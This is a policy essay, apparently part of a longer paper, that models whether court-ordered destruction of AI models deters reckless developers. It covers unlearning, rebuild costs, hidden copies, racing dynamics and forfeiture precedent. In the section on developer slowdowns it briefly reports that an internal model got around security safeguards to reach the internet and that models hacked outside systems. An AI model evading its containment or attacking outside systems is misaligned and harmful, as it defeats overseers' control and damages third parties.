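A developer might offer to remove the offending part of a model and keep the rest through machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular data. This seldom fits a case of recklessness, where the data may be lawful. Unlearning might remove a specific piece of dangerous knowledge, but the developer would keep nearly everything of commercial value, so it would have little to fear from an order to unlearn.

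Unlearning may not be an adequate remedy for unlawful data either. *Position* assumes for the sake of argument that it works perfectly, so that a model's answers are indistinguishable from those of a model that never saw the data. It argues that the developer would still be liable for the unlawful copies it made during training. Regulators have left room for stronger measures. Kawrani and Joshi, writing for the Tech Law Forum at India's NALSAR University, cite a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The opinion allows for erasing a whole model where partial deletion is not feasible.

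Kawrani and Joshi also note that no accepted standard exists for deciding whether a model has unlearned enough. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) uses the most direct test, which is to train two groups of models, one with the disputed data and one without, and compare how well they predict that data. At $1 billion per model, training five models for each group would cost $10 billion, more than the developer would lose if a court destroyed its model.

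Tests that take fewer resources examine either a model's answers or its weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes these two approaches. Neither is conclusive. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that scores based on outputs can't prove forgetting. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 published models, found that some unlearning scores changed after a harmless recalibration. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out that damage to the whole model can erase the traces of a record even if the model has not selectively forgotten it. It also notes that an owner or regulator may have the model from before and after the change, while an ordinary user of an online service does not.

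### Spreading the weights before judgment

Copies that survive a destruction order reduce what the developer loses, so a developer that fears such an order has a reason to make them. For example, it could publish the model's weights and then argue that deletion would be pointless.

However, publishing the model would lose the developer some customers to cheaper providers. Suppose the model has 24 months of sales left, worth $12 billion, and publishing it would cut that by a fifth. The developer would give up $2.4 billion to avoid a possible loss of $7 billion, which is worthwhile only if the chance of an order is above 34 per cent. At the 1 per cent estimated earlier, no developer would publish for this reason alone. But once an agency has opened a case and has strong evidence, the chance might rise to 50 per cent. The threat could then push the developer into releasing a dangerous model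 to everyone, which would be worse than leaving the model with the developer.

Licensing the model widely may be more attractive, because licensees pay for their copies and could testify against deletion. US injunctions generally bind the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly help them disobey. The order would probably not bind a company that bought a copy in good faith a year earlier and runs it independently.

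Moving the weights abroad gives less protection than it seems to, because a US court has power over an American company and can order it to delete files in another country. Weights held by an independent foreign company are harder to reach. Perez describes two contrasting rulings on search engines. In *Equustek*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove results worldwide, while in *Google v. CNIL*, the EU's top court declined to require worldwide removal. Even a court willing to make a worldwide order would need some way to enforce it against a company with no staff or property in the court's country.

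### Closing the gaps

When a case begins, a court could stop the developer from spreading the weights by forbidding it to publish, transfer or license the model. The court could also require it to give a sealed copy to an independent custodian, which would preserve evidence and allow inspectors to test suspected descendants later. American copyright law already lets courts impound disputed articles while a case is pending. If the court also took the working copies, the developer would lose $0.5 billion a month before anyone had proved it did anything wrong, so a judge would need a much better reason to order that. The custodian would have to protect the sealed copy from thieves and destroy it when the case was over.

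A destruction order has to come early, because it can't recall weights that the developer published before the agency noticed a problem. But a law could make it a separate offence, with its own penalty, for a developer to publish a model it knew to be dangerous.

Orders that cover derivative models would strengthen the threat against the developer. If a successor is due in four months, destroying only the current model costs at most $2 billion. But the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording could be adapted to cover a successor trained on the deleted model's answers. The developer would then have to rebuild both models. Such an order wouldn't affect rivals outside the court's reach. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation either, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

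Courts also have to word a deletion order with evasion in mind. In *Epic v. Apple*, a court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. As Perez recounts, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. The court held Apple in contempt in 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention what it did. If the Court rules that it can't, a developer told to delete "the model" might argue that a slightly retrained version is a different model.

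Penalties for disobedience have to be large to make hiding a copy unprofitable. The developer loses $7 billion by complying and $1.55 billion by hiding a copy successfully. If being caught only means deleting the model and losing the $7 billion, the developer has nothing to lose by trying. With an extra fine of $5 billion, hiding still pays unless the chance of discovery is above about 52 per cent. A $20 billion fine would lower that threshold to about 21 per cent, if the developer could pay it. An executive who knowingly signs a false statement could also go to prison for up to five years for perjury, which may matter more to the executive than a fine the shareholders will pay.

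Whistleblowers could raise the chance of discovery. If two people know about a hidden copy and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is 65 per cent. Two people might keep a drive in a safe, but turning the copy into a product would involve engineers, managers and whoever approves the computing budget. Some of them would wonder how the company had trained a new model so cheaply.

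## How fast a destroyed model can be rebuilt

A developer that obeys a destruction order can still train an equivalent model, much as farmers replant coca after the authorities destroy it. The running example assumed retraining would cost $1 billion and, in the main case, take twelve months. Current figures suggest that a leading developer could do it faster, and possibly for less money.

### What a leading training run costs

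The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run cost $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours, measured in Nvidia H100s. Developers seldom publish such figures, and newer models may well have cost more. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

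The length of a training run depends on how many chips the developer has. With 100,000 H100s, 246 million chip-hours would take about three and a half months. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If Anthropic could spread the work perfectly across the data centre, it could repeat a run of that size in 15 days. It would take longer in practice, because some steps have to wait for others.

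Developers have mostly used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI found that leading training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Nine months is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the training run itself, provided the developer still has its chips.

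### Why the second training is cheaper

A developer spends heavily on finding out what works before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research computing went into the runs that produced released models. At OpenAI, it was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion in 2024. It was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that the companies never released.

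These are rough estimates for only three companies, but they show why training the model a second time would be cheaper. A developer that spent $10 billion on research computing, including $1 billion on the final run, would have to spend only the $1 billion again, because it keeps what it learned from the experiments.

Outsiders have largely reproduced other developers' models with much less information than those developers had. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. A developer rebuilding its own model would already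 know the full training method.

AI also does a growing share of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller increase in what people produced, with contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completing very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

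AI assistance shortens the human work in a rebuild, such as preparing data and working out why a run failed, but training on the chips still takes weeks or months. A destruction order might also deprive the developer of its best AI assistant, though the developer could use one of its older models or download an open-weight one.

### How the cost falls as a model ages

Better methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model that cost C₀ to train can be matched t years later for

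C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies Epoch AI's figures to a model that originally cost $1 billion to train.

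| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $710 million | $500 million |
| 10 times | $320 million | $100 million |
| 50 times | $140 million | $20 million |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic for a leading developer. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly anyone can match an ability that already exists. Developers that are catching up can train on the answers of stronger models, but a leader that has just lost the world's best model has no stronger one to learn from.

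A developer may still have records of the deleted model's answers, which are nearly as good as the model itself for training a replacement. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model. A developer with millions of users could have far more than that in its logs, so a court that wanted to slow the rebuild would have to include the logs in its order.

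Open-weight developers show how fast companies with less computing power can catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. A British government institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

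The lag limits the loss from a destruction order, because a developer whose best model was four months ahead of open-weight models could adapt one of them and sell that while it retrained its own. The lag doesn't directly measure T, because open-weight developers don't wait for a rival's release before they start training.

### The formula with current figures

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate S for a leading developer. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, but that figure includes research spending, which π leaves out because it would continue after an order. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

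Neither source lists the cost of serving customers as a separate figure, so several figures below are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the developer has no successor model ready when the order comes.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $5.7 billion | A third of $17 billion |
| Monthly cost of serving customers | $1.7 billion | Assumes half of all computing spending |
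| Monthly profit lost (π) | $2 billion | Assumes older models would keep half of the remaining $4 billion |
| Retraining cost (C) | $0.3 billion | Assumes a $1 billion first run, an order six months later and a tenfold yearly fall |
| Rebuild time (T) | 4 months | Assumes three months of training and one of testing |
| Gain from the shortcut (G) | $8 billion | Assumes release four months early |

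The loss is then

S = $0.3 billion + ($2 billion × 4) = $8.3 billion

The threat deters only if p is above 0.96. In the original example, with a twelve-month rebuild, p had to exceed only 0.29.

Retraining now costs the developer only about five days of profit, compared with two months in the original example. Even if it had to pay the full $1 billion again, p would still have to exceed 0.89. When C is this small, π almost cancels out, because a more profitable model increases the gain and the loss together. If m is the number of months gained by the shortcut, the condition becomes roughly

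p > m ÷ T

Cheaper training therefore weakens the threat less than faster training does. More chips and better AI assistance reduce T, while longer training runs increase it. With the same gain, p would have to exceed 0.65 if rebuilding took six months, 0.44 if it took nine and 0.33 if it took twelve.

### What could slow the rebuild

A shortage of chips is the most obvious obstacle to rebuilding quickly. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own needs first. Nolan adds that Anthropic pays much more for computing power on short contracts than on long ones.

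But a destruction order would also free the chips that had been running the model for customers. A large developer could train on those, so chips would be a serious obstacle mainly for a small company or one whose suppliers cut it off. The developer would still owe its suppliers money, even with no model to sell. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, although its commitments will grow.

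Losing customers permanently could cost the developer more than the rebuild. If it earned $4 billion a month before research costs and a tenth of its business never came back, it would lose $0.4 billion a month, or $9.6 billion over two years. S would rise to $17.9 billion, and the threat would work if p were above about 0.45.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a short absence does much less damage. It withdrew its two most capable models for up to 19 days in June, and its revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the following quarter. Growth had been 144 per cent in the quarter before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to complaints about Anthropic's models and to stronger competition. However, customers could keep using Anthropic's other models during the withdrawal, and might be less patient if the best one were unavailable for six months.

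Staff might leave the developer after a destruction order, especially if much of their pay is in shares that have lost value. A rival that hired them would learn how the model was built, while the developer would have to work out again whatever they hadn't written down. The order could therefore strengthen a reckless developer's competitors even if that developer rebuilt its model.

The speed of rebuilding may depend most on the wording of the order. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a fault doesn't force them to start again. A developer that kept a late checkpoint could finish the model in weeks or days. An order could also cover the training data, the code and the results of experiments. If the developer had to repeat all its research, C could approach $10 billion in the earlier example, instead of $1 billion. C would probably be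 far lower than $10 billion, because the researchers would remember which experiments were worth repeating.

### The court's clock and the model's

All these figures assume that the model is still the developer's best when the order arrives, which is unlikely given the FTC's record. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its work about five years after the company harvested Facebook users' data. The Everalbum order came four years after the company introduced its face-recognition feature, and the Ring order about six years after employees watched customers' videos. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before the FTC announced its case. None of these cases included a trial and appeals, which would add to the delay.

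AI companies replace their leading models within months. Release dates collected by Epoch AI show that OpenAI followed GPT-5, released in August 2025, with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026, or a new version about every nine weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and four successors by mid-April 2026, or one about every twelve weeks. Companies often keep selling an older version for a while, but deleting it does them little harm once most customers have moved on.

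Let L be the number of months for which a model earns its extra profit, and D the number of months between its release and the order. The developer will either rebuild the model or do without it, whichever is cheaper, so

S = the smaller of C + πT and π × (L − D)

A destruction order costs the developer nothing if it comes after the model has stopped making money. Suppose the model in the example earns a profit of $2 billion a month for twelve months. An order after three months would cost the developer $8.3 billion, because rebuilding the model would be cheaper than losing the remaining nine months of profit. An order after ten months would cost $4 billion, the profit from the last two months. An order after four years would cost nothing, so the developer would keep the $8 billion it gained from the shortcut even if it were certain to lose the case.

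*The New York Times* faces the same problem with its request to destroy OpenAI's GPT models. An order to destroy GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the newspaper sued, would now hardly affect the company's business.

Governments can suspend a model much faster than they can have one destroyed. The US government in effect suspended Anthropic's two models in June 2026, but a judge would be reluctant to order a model destroyed before deciding the case. If a judge suspended the model until the trial, the developer would lose its profit during the suspension, and deleting the model afterward would add little to that loss.

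### Orders that cover successors

A late order can still cost the developer a lot if it covers the models that replaced the original. Suppose the developer's current model descends from the one it released recklessly, and its only unaffected models are too old to sell. It would lose the whole $4 billion a month and have to pay $1 billion to retrain a current model. With a four-month rebuild, S would be $17 billion, and the threat would deter the developer if p were above 0.47. If the order also covered data and lengthened the rebuild to six months, S would be $25 billion and the threshold would be 0.32. As long as the developer was still selling a descendant of the original model, four years of litigation would not reduce these losses.

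The case for extending a destruction order to a successor model is strongest when the developer made the successor by further training the deleted weights. Lee and colleagues explain that developers often adapt the model from the first phase of training, the base model, for different purposes. If the reckless decision concerned the base model, every model built on it may be dangerous in the same way. Training records would show which models were built on it.

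A successor trained on the deleted model's answers has a weaker connection to it. The developer may have used millions of answers to teach the successor a skill, or a few hundred to check its grammar. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would cover both. It could also apply to companies that never meant to copy the model, because AI-written text is now common on the web. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might come from distillation or from training on web pages. A court could avoid this problem by limiting its order to successors that gained a substantial part of their ability from the deleted model, though experts would disagree about what was substantial.

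If the deleted model wrote some of the software used to train its successor, a broad deletion order might also cover the successor for that reason alone. Since AI agents now write so much of the code at leading developers, such a rule could cover nearly everything a developer made afterwards.

The training data and the developer's own methods existed before the deleted model, and the developer needs them for every model it makes. For copyright cases, Lee and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from no liability to a complete shutdown of generative AI. An order against a reckless developer could come close to a complete shutdown for that one company. The order would amount to a ban on the business if the developer could not start again the next day, with lawful data and proper safety tests, and sell the result.

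Even a milder order would sometimes destroy a successor that the developer had tested properly. Destroying it might be a fair way to take back an advantage gained by cutting corners, but it would not make anyone safer. A court could instead bar the successor only for as long as the unfair lead would have lasted.

A developer could also prepare for an order that covered successor models. When an agency opened a case, the developer could start a second line of models that used neither the disputed model's weights nor its outputs. If this cost $1 billion and avoided a $17 billion loss, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of an order was above about 6 per cent. The developer could build its later models on the second line and be selling them by the time the court ruled. To prevent this, the court would have to forbid models made with the same data, code and staff, which would amount to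 banning the business.

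## What competition does to the threat

The developer in the running example gained $2 billion by cutting corners. With a close rival, it might gain far more, because the first company to reach a new level of ability can win customers and investors from the others and use its model to build the next one sooner. Competition therefore raises G, the gain that the expected sanction must exceed. It can also raise the loss from a destruction order if the order comes early enough for a rival to take the lead.

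### Why racing teams skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

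Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε × se/μ on average. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

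s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

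| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

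The race model includes no legal sanction, but one is simple to add. Suppose a team that takes no precautions expects the sanction to cut the value of winning by a fraction k, and that this expected loss falls steadily to zero as the team approaches complete safety. With μ and e both 1, teams choose complete safety only if k is at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of teams. That minimum is half the value of winning for two teams and four-fifths for five, so a race with more teams needs a stronger threat.

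Several companies make money from AI at once, and a company that loses the lead in spring may regain it by autumn, so real developers aren't in a single race with one winner. The figures in the table are therefore not forecasts, but they show why a developer may take a risk it would reject without competitors.

### Two developers and one lead

Suppose two developers compete for a lead worth $10 billion. If both take care, or both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how much a developer wins on average.

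| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer cuts corners | $8 billion | $5 billion |

Cutting corners is worth $3 billion to each developer whatever its rival does, so both do it. Each still has an even chance of winning, so neither has gained anything, and the public is in more danger. If the winner had to pay $2.5 billion to recover from a destruction order but kept its lead, the threat could not deter either developer, because even a certain order would cost less than the $3 billion gain.

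An order that takes away the lead is a much stronger threat. Suppose each reckless developer has a chance p of losing its model before it can profit from the lead. If it does, the prize passes to its rival, unless the rival has also lost its model. For simplicity, the calculation excludes the cost of rebuilding and treats the two developers' chances of an order as independent.

If the rival takes care, a reckless developer wins 80 per cent of the time and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p. It expects 8 × (1 − p) billion dollars, while a careful developer expects $5 billion. Care is the better choice if

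5 > 8 × (1 − p), or p > 0.375

If the rival cuts corners, a careful developer wins outright 20 per cent of the time, and takes the prize from a sanctioned rival in a further 80 per cent × p of cases. A reckless developer wins half the time and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p. It can also take the prize from a sanctioned rival, but only if it escapes an order itself. Care is the better choice if

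2 + 8p > 5 × (1 − p) + 5p × (1 − p), or p > about 0.31

When p is above 0.375, each developer does better by taking care, whatever the other does. When p is below about 0.31, both cut corners. In between, each does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one may take care while the other cuts corners.

The threat now deters developers because one that loses its model also loses its lead to a rival. It deters them only if the order comes while the lead still matters, so an agency would probably have to suspend the model first and seek its destruction later.

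The threat is weaker against competition from a reckless foreign developer that the court can't reach. If the home developer takes care, it expects only $2 billion, because no court will take the prize from its rival. If it cuts corners, it expects 5 × (1 − p) billion dollars, and the foreign rival takes the prize whenever a court strips the home developer of it. Care is the better choice only if

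2 > 5 × (1 − p), or p > 0.6

### How developers respond to competition

Developers have cited competition when loosening their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to test and safeguard advanced models. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to keep such commitments while competitors pressed ahead.

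In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both do better by cooperating but each has reason not to.

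In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within nine hours.

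On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord calling for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report suggests that self-policing may not be enough, and evidence that executives dismissed such warnings could help an agency prove recklessness.

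Some developers slowed down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained leading model in research to improve later ones. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. But earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

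These delays show that competition does not always prevent a developer from acting alone, but some developers can wait more easily than others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. In the analysis by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader can be safer when it is further ahead. A destruction order that put the leader level with its nearest rival could therefore make the rest of the race more dangerous.

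The companies may also have been responding to a threat of regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety before growth may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If so, the prospect of new laws was already influencing what they promised, though it is harder to know how much it influenced their decisions about training.

Competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that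 Anthropic's rivals then also copy its speed, and that this is a poor bargain if its safety practices are inadequate.

### A threat that binds every developer

If every developer faced the same threat, careful developers would have less reason to fear losing to reckless ones. In the two-developer example, each developer expects $5 billion whether both take care or both cut corners. A rule that made both take care would therefore cost them nothing and make the public safer. So a developer might support a threat against its own models if its rivals faced it too.

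A common threat could also slow developers down without the legal difficulty of coordinating. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. If two developers each slowed down to avoid losing a model, they would not need an agreement.

But for the threat to work, each developer has to believe it applies to its rival as much as to itself. If a developer thinks its rival is cutting corners and has only a 10 per cent chance of losing its model, it expects to win $2.8 billion by taking care. By cutting corners, it expects to win $5.5 billion × (1 − p), where p is its own chance of losing its model. It will take care only if p is above about 0.49. A probability of 0.4, which looked high enough to deter both developers, would therefore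 fail if one of them doubted that the other would be caught.

Independent evaluators could reduce this doubt. The findings of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that evaluators should be careful about what they reveal, because teams take more risks when they know how capable every team is. An evaluator could tell rivals that a developer had completed its safety tests without telling them how well its new model performed.

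The threat would also need to come from a government with power over all the main competitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Amodei has called for federal legislation, including speed limits on using AI to improve AI. But even a federal law would not give American courts the same power over Chinese developers.

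### A threat that stops at the border

In the example with a foreign rival, each developer has an even chance of leading if both cut corners and neither faces a threat. If the home developer alone faces a 30 per cent chance of losing its model, it still cuts corners, but the rival's chance of leading rises to 65 per cent. If that chance of loss is above 60 per cent, the home developer takes care, and the rival leads 80 per cent of the time. A national threat therefore helps the foreign rival whether or not it deters the home developer, and a threat too weak to deter makes neither developer more careful.

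Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, chiefly China. If they slowed down more than that, Amodei argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Berkowitz reports that the former Trump official David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

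The time the United States would lose depends on whether the threat is carried out. Destroying one company's model would set back that company, but its American rivals could serve its customers. Perez recounts that when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable abilities. If that was true, the restriction did little to weaken the country's overall position.

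A successful threat could slow every American developer, because they would all spend time on precautions. If the American lead is about four months, roughly the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, an extra month of testing would use up a quarter of it. The case for a national threat is therefore much stronger if the precautions it encourages are quick.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether losing the lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. A country might lead in some abilities for a few months without gaining military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. If a Chinese lead would be brief and limited, it might be reasonable to accept it to avoid a catastrophe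 at home. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China down in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips.

Courts may also have some power over a foreign developer that wants to sell to their citizens. Suppose half the $10 billion prize comes from markets where a home court could bar a reckless foreign rival. If the chance of being sanctioned, p, is the same for both developers, the level of p needed for the home developer to take care falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Barring a rival would not work well if it publishes its weights, because home companies could run the model themselves.

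Home developers might instead move abroad to escape the threat. If a destruction order would cost a developer $7 billion and there is a 30 per cent chance of one, a move that removed the threat would save it $2.1 billion on average. But the developer would have to persuade its staff to move and find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere. If each month of delay lost it $0.5 billion in profit, a delay of a little over four months would cancel the saving.

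Moving abroad may not remove the threat if the law applies to any developer that sells in the country. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he retracted this within days. The EU was too large a market to give up easily. A smaller country, or a single American state, would have less power to make a developer follow its rules.

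A developer is more likely to move one dangerous project abroad than its whole business. It could run a risky test in a foreign data centre, or let a foreign affiliate train the model, and bring the results home. A law against reckless development would therefore have to cover what a company and its affiliates did abroad. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to do their most dangerous work where regulators could see the least.

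### Rivals who sue or inform

A developer has a strong reason to report a reckless rival if destroying the rival's model would give the developer the lead. If that lead were worth $10 billion, a complaint that cost $50 million to prepare would be worth making even if its chance of success were just above 0.5 per cent. Rivals could be useful informants because they employ experts who can recognise a rushed release, and they may hire people who worked on it. Their complaints would make an agency more likely to discover recklessness.

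The same incentive would encourage weak complaints against careful developers. Suppose these complaints misled courts so often that a careful developer had a 25 per cent chance of losing its model. In the two-developer example, p would then have to exceed about 0.45, instead of 0.375, to make care the better choice. Even a failed complaint could help a rival by frightening the developer's customers and occupying its engineers for months.

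AI companies and their owners already take disputes with rivals to courts and governments. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked the court to stop it from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. The judge refused in March 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which Anthropic accuses Chinese rivals of running. A complaint can serve the company that makes it and still be justified, so an agency should judge the evidence rather than the motive.

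American antitrust law does little to discourage such complaints, because it generally lets companies sue and lobby against competitors unless their claims are baseless. A safer design would let rivals submit evidence but have a public agency decide whether to seek destruction. The agency could also wait to suspend a model until its own experts had checked the complaint, so that a rival could not take the lead merely by making an accusation.

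Rivals may stay silent if they have been reckless themselves. A developer that reports a competitor for skipping a safety test invites that competitor to examine the developer's own testing, and employees who move between the two may know both companies' secrets. If every developer is reckless, each could have evidence against the others but not report them for fear of being reported in return.

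## What the record of asset forfeiture shows

Governments have never destroyed a model to punish a reckless developer, but they have seized or destroyed many other things that people used to break the law, including cars, fishing boats, coca plants and websites. If deterrence depends on p × S, people should have changed their behaviour most where they were likely to lose something they could not easily replace.

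### Police who keep what they seize

American police and prosecutors can use civil forfeiture to keep property they connect to a crime without convicting its owner. The case is formally against the property, so the owner has no right to a free lawyer. For most of US history, the government used civil forfeiture mainly in shipping and customs cases, for example to take a pirate ship whose owner was beyond the reach of American law. Congress extended it to the drug trade in the 1970s and 1980s. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 also let local police receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds from property they seized jointly with federal agencies.

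*Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2021) studies this rule by comparing states where the Act let police keep more of what they seized than before with states whose own laws already let them keep most of it. Crime fell by about 17 per cent in the first group.

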